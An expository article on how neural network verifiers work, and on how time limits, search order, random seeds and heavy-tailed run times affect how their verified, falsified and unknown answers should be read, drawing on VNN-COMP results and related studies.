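# How much assurance neural network verifiers give when their results depend on time limits, random seeds and software versions

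## What a neural network verifier does and what its answers mean

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that a neural network has a stated property for every input in a region. Testing can expose errors, but it checks only a sample of inputs. A verifier reasons about the whole region at once, so it can in principle prove that the region contains no errors. Much of the demand comes from engineers who want to use networks in aircraft, vehicles, robots and power systems, where good test results do not establish that the system is safe.

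Neural network verification is a young field. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 2001 method for networks with one hidden layer, and credits work from 2017 with the first results on non-trivial networks. Since 2020, a yearly competition called VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on the same problems.

A verifier's result comes from software that searches by rules of thumb (heuristics), stops at a time limit and usually calculates with rounded numbers, even though it looks like a mathematical verdict. The verifier may therefore return no answer, or return one that is false. A safety argument that doesn't separate these two problems may treat a missing answer as a sign of danger, or treat getting the same answer every time as a sign that it is true.

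### The verification question

The standard example is an image classifier. Take an image x₀ that the network assigns to the correct class c, and write s(x, j) for the score that the network gives class j on input x. The margin of the correct class is its lead over the best of the others:

m(x) = s(x, c) − max s(x, j), with the maximum over all j ≠ c.

The network is locally robust at x₀ if

m(x) > 0 for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

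The condition on x means that no pixel value differs from its value in x₀ by more than ε. The correct class keeps the highest score however someone alters the image within that limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of problems with ε = 1/255, one brightness step, on images made of 3,072 colour values. Each value can stay the same, rise one step or fall one step, which gives up to 3³⁰⁷² different images. That number has 1,466 digits, so there are far too many images to test one by one.

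Robustness is one of many properties a verifier can check. In Bunel and colleagues' general formulation, the user supplies a network f, a bounded input region C and a property P, and the verifier must show that P holds for f(x) at every x in C. For ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, the properties concern which advisory the networks give in a certain range of flight situations. For a network that predicts the remaining life of an aircraft component, one property is monotonicity, which requires the prediction to move in the right direction as an input changes. Bunel and colleagues show how to encode any and/or combination of linear inequalities on the outputs in a few extra layers, so that the verifier only has to check whether the minimum of a single output over C is above zero.

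An *instance* consists of a network, a property with its input region, and a time limit. A proof for one instance covers only that input region, so a classifier proven robust around one photograph may not be robust around another.

### Three answers

A verifier returns one of three answers. *Verified* means it has shown that no input in the region violates the property, and *falsified* means it has found an input that does. *Unknown* means it has done neither, usually because time ran out. Result files often record verified as UNSAT and falsified as SAT, because solvers search for an input that satisfies the conditions for a counterexample.

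A falsified answer is far easier for outsiders to check than a verified one, because it comes with a concrete input that anyone can run the network on. A verified answer normally comes with no supporting evidence, so anyone who relies on it has to trust the whole program. An unknown answer leaves open whether the property is true or false.

A verifier has *soundness* if every verified answer it gives is true. It has *completeness* if, given enough time and memory, it always ends in verified or falsified. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always reports unknown is sound. Not every tool is designed to have both properties. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant in VNN-COMP, samples the network, estimates the range of its outputs from the samples, and reports verified if that estimate excludes a violation. Its description calls such answers high-confidence but unsound. Papers also differ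 in how they use these terms. Bunel and colleagues apply "unsound" to methods that can only refute properties, such as a search for counterexamples.

### Bounds and case splits on a small example

Most of these networks alternate linear layers with a simple non-linear function, the ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive, in which case it outputs that input, and off when its input is negative, in which case it outputs zero. The kink at zero makes the verification problem hard, since linear programming would solve it quickly if the network had no ReLUs.

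Consider the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on the region −1 ≤ x ≤ 1,

with the claim that f(x) < 1.5 throughout. A person sees that f(x) is just |x|, so its maximum is 1 and the claim is true. A verifier has to get there by calculation.

It starts with *bound propagation*, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the network's values layer by layer. The simplest version uses intervals. Since x lies in [−1, 1], so does −x. Each ReLU then outputs a value in [0, 1], and the sum lies in [0, 2]. The upper limit of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, while f could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

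*Branch and bound* deals with this by splitting the question into cases. Here the verifier cuts the region at x = 0. For x in [0, 1], the first neuron outputs at most 1 and the second outputs exactly 0, so f is at most 1. For x in [−1, 0], the first outputs exactly 0 and the second at most 1, so f is again at most 1. The two cases cover the whole region and f stays below 1.5 in both, so the verifier reports verified. Over the full region both neurons were *unstable*, meaning that each could be on or off depending on x, but after the cut neither is unstable in either case.

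If the claim had been f(x) < 0.8, bounding the two halves would not have settled it. The bound on [0, 0.5] drops to 0.5, which proves the claim there, but the bound on [0.5, 1] stays at 1, so the verifier would have split again. Testing x = 1 gives f(1) = 1, which is a counterexample. A verifier can answer "falsified" after finding one such input, but it can answer "verified" only after proving the claim in every case.

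Current verifiers mostly use sharper bounds than intervals. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the linear kind. If a ReLU's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) is an upper bound on its output, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound. In the example, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two cancels x and shows that f is at most 1, without any split. Unlike intervals, linear bounds keep track of how neurons depend on the same input.

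On larger networks, linear bounds are often not tight enough either, so verifiers also use splitting. Most modern verifiers combine the two techniques, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). They can split the input region, as above, or fix an unstable neuron to on or off. Fixing a neuron may not tighten the bound, however. In the example, setting the first neuron to on means x ≥ 0. If the verifier does not also apply that condition to the second neuron, the interval for −x remains [−1, 1] and the bound on f is still 2. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the same weakness in linear bounds and the usual remedy, a method called β-CROWN, which includes the split conditions in the bound calculation.

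Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2026, usually works. It first runs a quick search for a counterexample, using gradient descent on the margin from many starting points. If that fails, it makes one pass of bound propagation. If the bounds are inconclusive, it starts branch and bound, processing thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor and searching again for counterexamples along the way.

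### Why verifiers need heuristics

Splitting on neurons can make a verifier complete for ReLU networks because the splitting must eventually end. With n unstable neurons there are at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and each full pattern leaves a linear program that a solver can settle exactly. Completeness can still be of little practical use, because the number of patterns can be enormous. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds usually settle cases long before the pattern is full, and the best tools in 2026 answered all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of about two minutes each, but similar speed is not guaranteed on other networks.

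Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, but a method that was fast on every instance could also be used to solve many other hard problems quickly. For example, a VNN-COMP benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turns random 3-SAT logic formulas into ReLU networks. Each input stands for a true/false variable. One half of the hidden layer computes the formula. The other half makes a second output positive whenever an input is anything but 0 or 1, and the property rules out a positive second output. The network has a counterexample exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, so a verifier that was always fast could be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

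We don't know whether exponential time is unavoidable, and P versus NP remains open. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog *Computational Complexity*. The result has not made any verifier faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory.

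Verifiers therefore depend on heuristics to keep the tree of cases small, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) also stresses. They use these heuristics at four points.

The choice of split has the most visible effect. α,β-CROWN's simplest rule cuts the longest side of the input region. A smarter rule multiplies the length of each side by the slope of the linear bound in that direction and cuts the side with the largest product. If a region has sides of length 2 and 1 and slopes of 0.1 and 3, the products are 0.2 and 3, so the simple rule cuts the first side and the smarter rule cuts the second. Li and colleagues usually prefer the smarter rule but warn that it does not always help. Other verifiers score unstable neurons instead of input directions, and each uses a different scoring method.

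Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line for a ReLU, but some give much better bounds than others. In the example, slopes a and b for the two neurons yield f(x) ≥ (a − b)x. The lower bound is 0, which is exact, when a = b, but −1, which is worse than plain intervals achieve, when a = 1 and b = 0. α,β-CROWN improves its slopes by gradient ascent, so the quality of its bounds depends on how long and how well the optimisation runs.

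A search for counterexamples needs a starting point. Suppose we use a gradient search to look for a counterexample to f(x) < 0.8. A search that starts at x = 0.1 climbs straight to x = 1, but one that starts exactly at x = 0 has no direction to move in, because a ReLU's slope at 0 is set to 0 by common convention. Programs commonly choose starting points at random, which is one way the random seed can affect a result.

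Finally, the verifier has to choose which open case to work on next. If the property is true, it has to close every case, so the order matters mainly in tools that use results from one case to prune another. If the property is false, the order can determine whether the verifier finds a counterexample early or runs out of time on other cases.

### Answer changes and contradictions

Suppose the verifier calculates in exact arithmetic and its program is correct. Every bound it computes is then true, whichever slopes it used, and the pieces of a split always cover the region they came from, wherever the cut falls. A verified answer means that true bounds proved the property on every piece. A falsified answer means that the verifier evaluated the network at an input and found that the output violated the property. Under these assumptions, the seed, the splitting rule and the order of cases can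 affect whether and when the verifier gives an answer, but not whether the answer is correct.

An *answer change* is a switch between unknown and a definite answer when only the seed, the settings, the software version, the hardware or the time limit changes. It can make a published result hard to reproduce, but the two results don't contradict each other. If a sound verifier reports verified in one run and unknown in nine others, the proof from the one run still holds. In statistical testing, by contrast, it would be a serious fault to run a test ten times and report only the one favourable outcome.

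A *contradiction* occurs when one run reports verified and another reports falsified for the same instance. At least one run is wrong, so one of the assumptions above has failed. The cause may be rounding, a bug, or two programs reading the same file differently. Ladner and colleagues recall that the first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's format for properties, had no well-defined syntax, so tool developers wrote their own parsers, which accepted slightly different syntax. A second version with a formal grammar came out in 2026. Running the network on the reported counterexample usually shows which run is wrong, unless the input is so close to the boundary that rounding decides the outcome.

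A lack of contradictions between runs is weak evidence that a verifier's answers are correct, because a fault in one of its bounds can make it return the same false "verified" under every seed. Repeating a run measures how reliably the verifier returns an answer, but checking whether the answer is true requires a method independent of that verifier.

### VNN-COMP and the size of network that verifiers handle

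Most public evidence on verifiers comes from VNN-COMP. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost, with common file formats, a time limit for each instance and settings chosen by the tool developers. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and an answer of "unknown" scores 0, so guessing gains points on average only if more than 93.75% of guesses are right. This discourages careless answers, but anyone relying on a verifier for an aircraft would want a much stricter threshold.

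Nobody knows the true answer to most instances in advance, so a verified answer counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won the 2026 main track with 2,344 points out of 2,400. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second with 2,279. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, scored 1,814, and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, scored 1,726. The table shows some of the networks involved, with figures from Ladner and colleagues.

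| Task | Kind of network | Parameters | Inputs | Correct answers by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advisories (ACAS Xu) | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | Fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Power-grid control (ml4acopf) | ReLU, sigmoid and trigonometric functions | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 68 of 69 |
| Traffic signs | Convolutional, with weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
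| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | Convolutional, residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Photographs (VGG16) | Convolutional | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the table was fully solved, while transformers about two thousand times smaller were not. The VGG16 properties range from changing one pixel to changing all of them, and a small region can leave most neurons of a huge network stable. Bunel and colleagues also found that difficulty depends on ε as well as network size. The transformer results also partly reflect selection, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed those problems, had removed the instances that simple bounds could prove and those where an attack found a counterexample.

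The same transformer problems show a limit of the scoring. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported "verified" on all 200 and received full marks, well ahead of every higher-ranked tool. No other tool produced a counterexample, but the proposers had already filtered out the easy ones, so Ladner and colleagues include a warning that this set may fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's 200 answers may all be correct, but the competition result does not establish that.

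α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track instances correctly, or 94%. A verifier's *coverage* is the share of instances with a verified or falsified answer. The 94% figure is a poor guide to coverage on a new network, since almost a third of the instances come from the small sentence classifiers alone. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain entrant that searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never splits, answered 1,551 correctly, or 46%, which is a better indication of what a non-specialist might get.

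None of these networks is a large language model. The sentence classifiers come closest, but a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The proof covers only the network that takes these numbers as input, which has a single hidden layer.

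## What a time limit does to the results

Each instance includes a time limit, so it tests whether the verifier can prove or refute the property within, say, two minutes on a particular machine.

### Where the limits come from

VNN-COMP's time limits are set to fit a fixed total for each benchmark, not to match how long an engineer could wait for a proof about an aircraft. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the limits of all instances in one benchmark may add up to at most six hours. The people who propose a benchmark can divide this time into six instances of an hour each, or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. The 1,080 sentence-classifier instances get 20 seconds each and the 45 traffic-sign instances get 480 seconds each, and both sets total exactly six hours.

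When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 instances, or just under six hours in total. The 2026 competition kept that limit, and slower tools can still come close to it. On the first ACAS Xu instance, Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier nnenum took 1 second, α,β-CROWN took 2.4 seconds and NNV took 98 seconds. Under a 90-second limit, NNV would have returned "unknown" for a property that the other two tools prove.

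Since 2025 the competition has given no extra points for speed, so an answer after 115 seconds earns as much as an answer after 1 second. The organisers measure how long each tool takes to start up and adjust its time limits to compensate. In 2026 this overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. Without the adjustment, ACT would have spent more than half of a 20-second limit starting up.

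### Why the verified share is only a lower bound

Competition reports usually show results as a cactus plot, a curve showing how many instances a tool solves within each length of time. Suppose tool A solves five instances in 1, 2, 3, 80 and 300 seconds, and tool B solves them in 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 seconds. A leads three to zero with a limit of 10 seconds, but B leads five to three with a limit of 60 seconds. A ranking of verifiers therefore holds only for the time limit used to produce it.

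For a single tool the curve can only rise, because a longer limit keeps the earlier answers and may add new ones. (A tool that plans its search around the limit could be an exception.) Let v(T) be the share of instances verified within T, f(T) the share falsified, and p the share on which the property is really true. If the verifier is sound, then

v(T) ≤ p ≤ 1 − f(T).

The gap between the two ends is the share of unknown answers. How fast it shrinks as the time limit increases depends on the distribution of solving times, which can have a very long tail.

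The gap can be large enough to affect a choice between networks. Ladner and colleagues report runs of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 reached the limit without an answer. Two of the classifiers work on CIFAR-10 photographs with ε = 2/255, and one is a wider version of the other:

| Classifier | Correct and verified | Timed out | Possible range for the robust share |
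|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04%–72.62% |
| Wider | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28%–74.61% |

The standard network has a clearly higher verified share, but the ranges overlap, so the wider network may be more robust and just harder to verify.

The competition's organisers then drew 60 instances from these runs as a new benchmark, choosing 42 that α,β-CROWN had solved within 1,000 seconds and 18 on which it had timed out. In the competition, where the six-hour cap allows an average of at most 360 seconds per instance, it solved 38. The machine and the settings also differed, so the shorter limit may not explain the whole drop.

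### Three verifiers under the same limit

In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) ran three verifiers on the same hardware with a limit of 600 seconds per instance. The table shows how many instances each verifier solved, with total GPU hours in brackets, on the six benchmarks all three could handle. The first four benchmarks test classifiers of handwritten digits, and the last two test CIFAR-10 classifiers.

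| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | Oval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 100 (fully connected) | 960 | 868 (31) | 580 (67) | 430 (91) |
| 8 100 (fully connected) | 947 | 767 (41) | 501 (77) | 387 (95) |
| Conv Big | 929 | 918 (1.5) | 868 (11) | 842 (15) |
| Conv Small | 980 | 979 (1.3) | 931 (12) | 958 (6) |
| Marabou | 500 | 193 (52) | 176 (54) | 187 (53) |
| Oval21 | 500 | 210 (50) | 158 (58) | 201 (53) |

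On the 5 100 benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved twice as many instances as Oval in a third of the time. Another program could therefore settle at least 438 of Oval's "unknown" instances under the same time limit. Those "unknown" results are due to the limits of Oval's search and are not evidence of whether the network is safe. On the Marabou benchmark the three tools performed almost equally, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the network.

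The weaker verifier also uses more time because every unsolved instance runs to the limit. Oval left 530 instances of the 5 100 benchmark unsolved. At 600 seconds each, these took 88 hours, about 97% of its 91-hour total. For α,β-CROWN, the 92 unsolved instances account for about half of the total time.

### What an unfinished run leaves behind

A verifier that reaches its time limit has usually done a lot of work. It splits the problem into cases, or branches, and closes each branch once the bounds prove the property on it. When time runs out, it has some closed branches, some open ones that are still unproved, and a bound that covers the whole region.

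Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, give a small example. A network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and one output O, and the claim is that O + 2.5 > 0. The verifier computes a lower bound on O + 2.5 for each branch:

- The whole region has a bound of −2.7, which does not settle the claim.
- The first split gives two branches with bounds of −2.52 and −2.65.
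- The next splits give four branches with bounds of 0.23, 0.24, −0.75 and −2.

The two branches with positive bounds are closed. The *global bound*, which holds for the whole region, is the lowest of the four, −2. A run that stopped here would have failed to prove the claim but would have proved a weaker one, that O never falls below −4.5. The lowest value of O that an attack has found so far is an upper limit on the true minimum, so the run also gives a range that must contain the minimum.

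The global bound from an unfinished run proves a weaker claim than the property being checked. For an image classifier, this is of little use, because it shows only that no wrong class can score more than a certain amount above the correct one. It may be more useful in the power-grid benchmark, where the properties require that a network's predictions break physical constraints by no more than a set tolerance. There, the bound is a proven worst case that an engineer can compare with what the equipment can withstand.

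More time usually improves the bound, though not at every step. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, recorded the search trees of α,β-CROWN on five networks and found that the bound stayed the same or improved in 96.6% to 99.9% of the steps from a branch to a sub-branch. It got worse in the other steps because the tool optimises its slopes afresh on each branch and sometimes ends up with worse ones. The branch's bound still holds on the sub-branch, so a verifier can keep the better of the two.

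### Why the share of closed branches is not a probability

Closing 90% of branches does not mean the network is 90% likely to be safe. In the example from Fukuda and colleagues, two of the four branches are closed, but the property is false because the branch with the bound of −2 contains a real counterexample.

The share of branches or of the region that a verifier has closed is not the probability that a claim holds. For the earlier example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, the claim that f(x) < 0.8 on −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 is false. Suppose that a verifier cuts the region at 0 and then keeps halving every open piece, but never tests individual points. After five rounds of halving, each side has seven open pieces and three closed ones, which run from 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 0.78125, measured by distance from 0. The verifier has closed 6 of its 20 branches, or 30%, and these cover 78% of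 the region, although the probability that the claim holds is zero.

The share of branches closed also depends on how the verifier has divided the region. Splitting one open branch in two lowers the share without undoing any proof. Verifiers tend to close the easy branches early, so the open ones are not a random sample. If a counterexample exists, it must lie in an open branch.

The 78% is a guaranteed minimum for the probability that an input drawn uniformly at random from the region satisfies the property. But real inputs are seldom uniformly distributed, and an attacker would choose from the remaining 22%.

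### Splits on inputs and splits on neurons

In the example above, the verifier split the input region, so its closed branches form a region that can be stated explicitly. The run proved that f(x) < 0.8 whenever |x| ≤ 0.78125. With more inputs, each closed branch is a box with a lower and an upper limit for every input. An engineer could use the network only inside the proved boxes and switch to a simpler controller elsewhere.

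Splits on neurons don't directly give such a region, because a closed branch then covers all inputs that turn certain neurons on and certain others off. The boundary between on and off is flat for a neuron in the first layer. For a deeper neuron, it can bend wherever an earlier neuron switches, so the branch may have a complicated shape and an unknown size.

A branch may even contain no inputs. Splitting f on both of its neurons gives four branches, one for each on/off pattern. Both neurons are on only if x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, which means x = 0. Both are off only if x < 0 and −x < 0, which is impossible. A run that closed only these two branches would have closed half of its tree but proved the property for a single input.

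A user can still check whether a given input falls in a closed branch by running the network on it and comparing the neurons' states with the branch's conditions. But the user has no simple description of which inputs the proof covers.

Whether a verifier splits the inputs or the neurons depends mostly on the number of inputs. PyRAT splits the inputs on small problems and the neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so halving each input's range once gives 32 boxes. Doing the same for a small photograph with 3,072 colour values would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Usable partial proofs are therefore most likely for networks with few inputs, such as controllers.

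### Stopping a run on a prediction

An unfinished run does contain useful evidence about whether it will finish. Kaulen and colleagues used this evidence to stop hopeless runs early. Some of the features they recorded are fixed near the start:

- the lead of the correct class on the original image
- the smallest lead that an attack could find
- the first bounds
- the number of unstable neurons, which limits how deep the tree can grow

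Other quantities change during the search, including the global bounds, the number of branches, the share of branches closed, the depth of the tree and the time taken by the latest batch of cases.

Every 10 seconds, a classifier uses these features to predict whether the run will still be unsolved at 600 seconds. Each of these checkpoints has its own classifier, a random forest of 200 decision trees. If the classifier is more than 99% confident that the run will time out, the method stops the run and records "unknown".

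Across all verifiers and benchmarks, this method cut running time by 64% on average while solving a comparable number of instances. For α,β-CROWN, total running time over 11 benchmarks fell from 326 to 71 GPU hours, and 17 of 5,785 answers were lost. Kaulen and colleagues obtained these figures by simulating the method on recorded runs. The method also needs training data from the same verifier and benchmark, collected from runs that continue to the full time limit. The 64% does not account for the time those runs take, so a user with a new network and only a few instances would save less.

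The number of answers lost to early stopping varied by verifier and benchmark. On the Conv Small benchmark, early stopping saved a quarter of a GPU hour but lost 10 of α,β-CROWN's answers. On the Marabou benchmark, it lost 8 of VeriNet's 176 answers. The classifier wrongly stopped 53% of the Marabou instances that VeriNet would have solved after the first checkpoint. Kaulen and colleagues attribute this error rate to the small number of such instances, which gave the classifier little training data. A confidence threshold of 0.99 therefore does not guarantee an error rate of 1%.

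Early stopping can't make a "verified" answer false, because the classifier can only end a run and never closes a branch. But it can change what "unknown" means. Normally "unknown" means that the verifier ran for 600 seconds without finishing, but with early stopping it may mean that the classifier predicted the verifier would not finish. The two cases need separate labels in a results file, along with the time at which each run stopped. Otherwise a reader who sees "unknown, limit 600 seconds" will assume that the verifier had the full 600 seconds, and a comparison of two networks may partly reflect how well the classifier suits each of them.

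### How search order changes what gets solved in time

Under a time limit, the order in which a verifier visits the branches can determine whether it reaches an answer. Fukuda and colleagues tested this with a method called ABONN, which first visits the branches that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. It scores each open branch by its depth in the tree and by how far its bound falls short of zero, and adds a bonus for parts of the tree it has visited less. In the small example above, it goes straight to the branch with the bound of −2.65 and finds the counterexample after bounding five branches, compared with seven when working through the tree level by level.

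The main experiment on ABONN covered 552 instances with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. ABONN and the breadth-first baseline used the same bounding method and the same rule for choosing neurons, so they differed only in the order in which they explored subproblems.

| Network | Instances | Breadth-first | ABONN | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | 112 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| Digits, 4 layers | 104 | 59 | 57 | 43 |
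| CIFAR-10, base | 115 | 27 | 106 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 120 | 23 | 67 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 101 | 26 | 75 | 38 |

Changing the order raised coverage from 23% to 92% on the base CIFAR-10 network. It made almost no difference on the digit networks, where ABONN solved slightly fewer instances. The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less informative because the experiment ran on an eight-core processor, and α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from a graphics processor.

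Most of the gain came from false properties, as expected from a search for counterexamples, but ABONN was also faster on true properties for the deep CIFAR-10 network. Fukuda and colleagues suspect that the new order led the program to choose better neurons to split.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further with a tool called Oliva. One version of Oliva always takes the branch it ranks as most likely to contain a counterexample, and another makes some random choices early on. The random version explores the tree differently under each seed, so repeated runs can find counterexamples that a fixed order misses within the time limit.

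Ren and colleagues tried to save time on proofs instead. Along any path down the tree, the bound usually rises until it passes zero and the branch closes. They call the crossing points on all the paths the *verdict boundary*. An ordinary verifier recomputes the bounds after every split until it reaches the boundary. Their tool, BMiner, makes several splits at once and jumps to the predicted crossing. If the bound is −4 at the root and −3 after 10 splits, it would reach zero 40 splits from the root at that rate, so BMiner tries that depth next. It then searches backwards or forwards for the exact point.

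On 500 instances with a limit of 1,000 seconds, this version of BMiner cut the average time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. In the worst case it was 16.7% slower, because it had jumped too far and had to go back. Despite the time saved, BMiner solved only 14 more instances than α,β-CROWN (385 compared with 371).

Ren and colleagues also ran Oliva on these instances. It found 44 counterexamples and proved 284 properties, while α,β-CROWN found 7 and proved 364. This pattern fits the tools' designs, although they differ in more than search order. A user who looked only at proofs would prefer α,β-CROWN, even though it returned "unknown" on at least 37 instances for which Oliva found a counterexample.

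## Why some runs take far longer than others

In the comparisons above, each tool's designers had fixed the search order. Many search programs make some choices at random, so the order differs from run to run. In the late 1990s Carla Gomes and colleagues found that these random choices can change the solving time of a single problem by a factor of 100,000 or more. The solvers they studied, which were for logic and scheduling problems, search a tree of cases much as a neural network verifier does.

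### Ten thousand runs on one problem

In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), Gomes, Selman and colleagues used solvers that give a value to one variable at a time. When such a solver reaches a dead end, it backtracks by undoing its latest choice and trying another. It normally picks the variable with the best heuristic score, but Gomes and colleagues made it pick at random among all variables whose scores were within a set percentage of the best. The solver remained complete because it still kept track of the cases it had tried.

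One test problem was to complete a Latin square, an 11 × 11 grid in which each of 11 symbols must appear once in every row and column. The researchers filled in 30% of the cells and ran the solver on the rest 10,000 times, changing only the random seed. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of the runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not finished after a million.

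The average length of such runs is almost meaningless. As Gomes and colleagues added more runs on the Latin square problem, the average kept jumping because a single run occasionally took longer than all the earlier ones combined. The median, however, soon settled at one backtrack.

### Power-law tails

Let T be the time a run takes. Its distribution has a heavy tail if, for large t,

P(T > t) ≈ C · t^(−α),

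where C and α are positive constants. Gomes and colleagues use the term for α below 2. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite too if α is 1 or less. With an infinite mean, the average over more and more runs keeps growing instead of settling.

Under this law, doubling the time limit always multiplies the chance of no answer by 2^(−α). In the timetabling figures, raising the limit from 1,000 to 1,000,000 backtracks cuts the unsolved share from 20% to 5%. So 1,000^(−α) is about 1/4, which makes α about 0.20. Gomes and colleagues estimated 0.219 from the whole tail.

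Their eight estimates of α ranged from 0.10, for a problem of assigning a processor's registers, to 0.67. All are below 1, which is consistent with an infinite mean. At α = 0.10, the time limit must be about 1,000 times as long to halve the chance of getting no answer. The tail depends on the solver as well as the problem. On a logistics problem, α was 0.36 for the solver Satz and 0.67 for Relsat, which learns from its dead ends.

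### A model that produces the tail

Chen, Gomes and Selman (2001), in *Formal models of heavy-tailed behavior in combinatorial search*, showed how abstract models of tree search can produce heavy-tailed run times. The simplest kind of model assumes that each successive choice is bad with probability p, so a run makes b bad choices before a good one with probability (1 − p)p^b. It also assumes that the search takes time k^b to explore the useless part of the tree those bad choices lead to.

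Suppose the time limit is t = k^m. The run fails to finish if it makes more than m bad choices, and the probability of that is p^(m+1). Since m = ln t / ln k,

P(T > t) = p · t^(−α), with α = ln(1/p) / ln k.

The formula is exact when t is a power of k, and between those points the probability changes in steps. Bad luck becomes exponentially rarer as b increases, but the running time it causes also grows exponentially, so the probability follows a power law in t.

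The mean is the sum of (1 − p)p^b · k^b over all b, or

(1 − p)(1 + pk + (pk)² + …).

This sum is infinite when pk ≥ 1, or equivalently when α ≤ 1. The variance is infinite when pk² ≥ 1, because k² replaces k.

With p = 1/2 and k = 2, α is 1. The chance of getting no answer is 1/2 with a limit of 1 unit of time, 1/4 with 2 units and 1/8 with 4 units, so each doubling of the limit halves it. A run that has already lasted an hour has about an even chance of needing more than another hour. In the model, one run in 16 is still going after 10 units, compared with one in 1,024 if each run had an even chance of finishing in each unit of time.

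The table keeps p at 1/2 and varies k, the factor by which each bad choice multiplies the cost.

| k | α | Doubling the limit multiplies the chance of no answer by | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.64 | 0.16 | 1.4 | Finite |
| 1.5 | 1.71 | 0.31 | 2 | Infinite |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.71 | Infinite | Infinite |

Better bounds can therefore speed up a typical run and, if they lower k by closing useless branches sooner, also make very long runs rarer.

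A real search tree is finite, so the power law holds only up to a cut-off, and the true mean and variance are finite. Suppose p = 1/2, k = 2 and a run can make at most 30 bad choices in a row. Half of the runs take 1 unit of time, the mean is 16 units, the standard deviation is about 40,000 and the longest possible run takes about a billion. For a network with several hundred unstable neurons, the cut-off is far beyond any time limit.

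Gomes, Fernández and colleagues (2005) tested this explanation on random constraint problems in *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions*. They ran each problem at least 10,000 times with no time limit, recording the depth of every part of the tree that contained no solution and how fast the work of exploring such a part grew with its depth. On one problem, these measurements correspond to p = 0.66 and k = 4.8, which predict α = 0.26, and the value estimated from the running times was 0.27. On another, the predicted and estimated values were both 0.44.

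The heavy tails appeared only on loosely constrained problems, which have many solutions. Adding constraints made the runs almost uniformly long and removed the heavy tails. Some runs on the loosely constrained problems were still longer than any on the tightly constrained ones, because the search tree of a loosely constrained problem can have a very large useless part. With more efficient solvers, heavy tails also appeared on more tightly constrained problems, so improving solvers does not necessarily remove them.

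### Small sets of decisive variables

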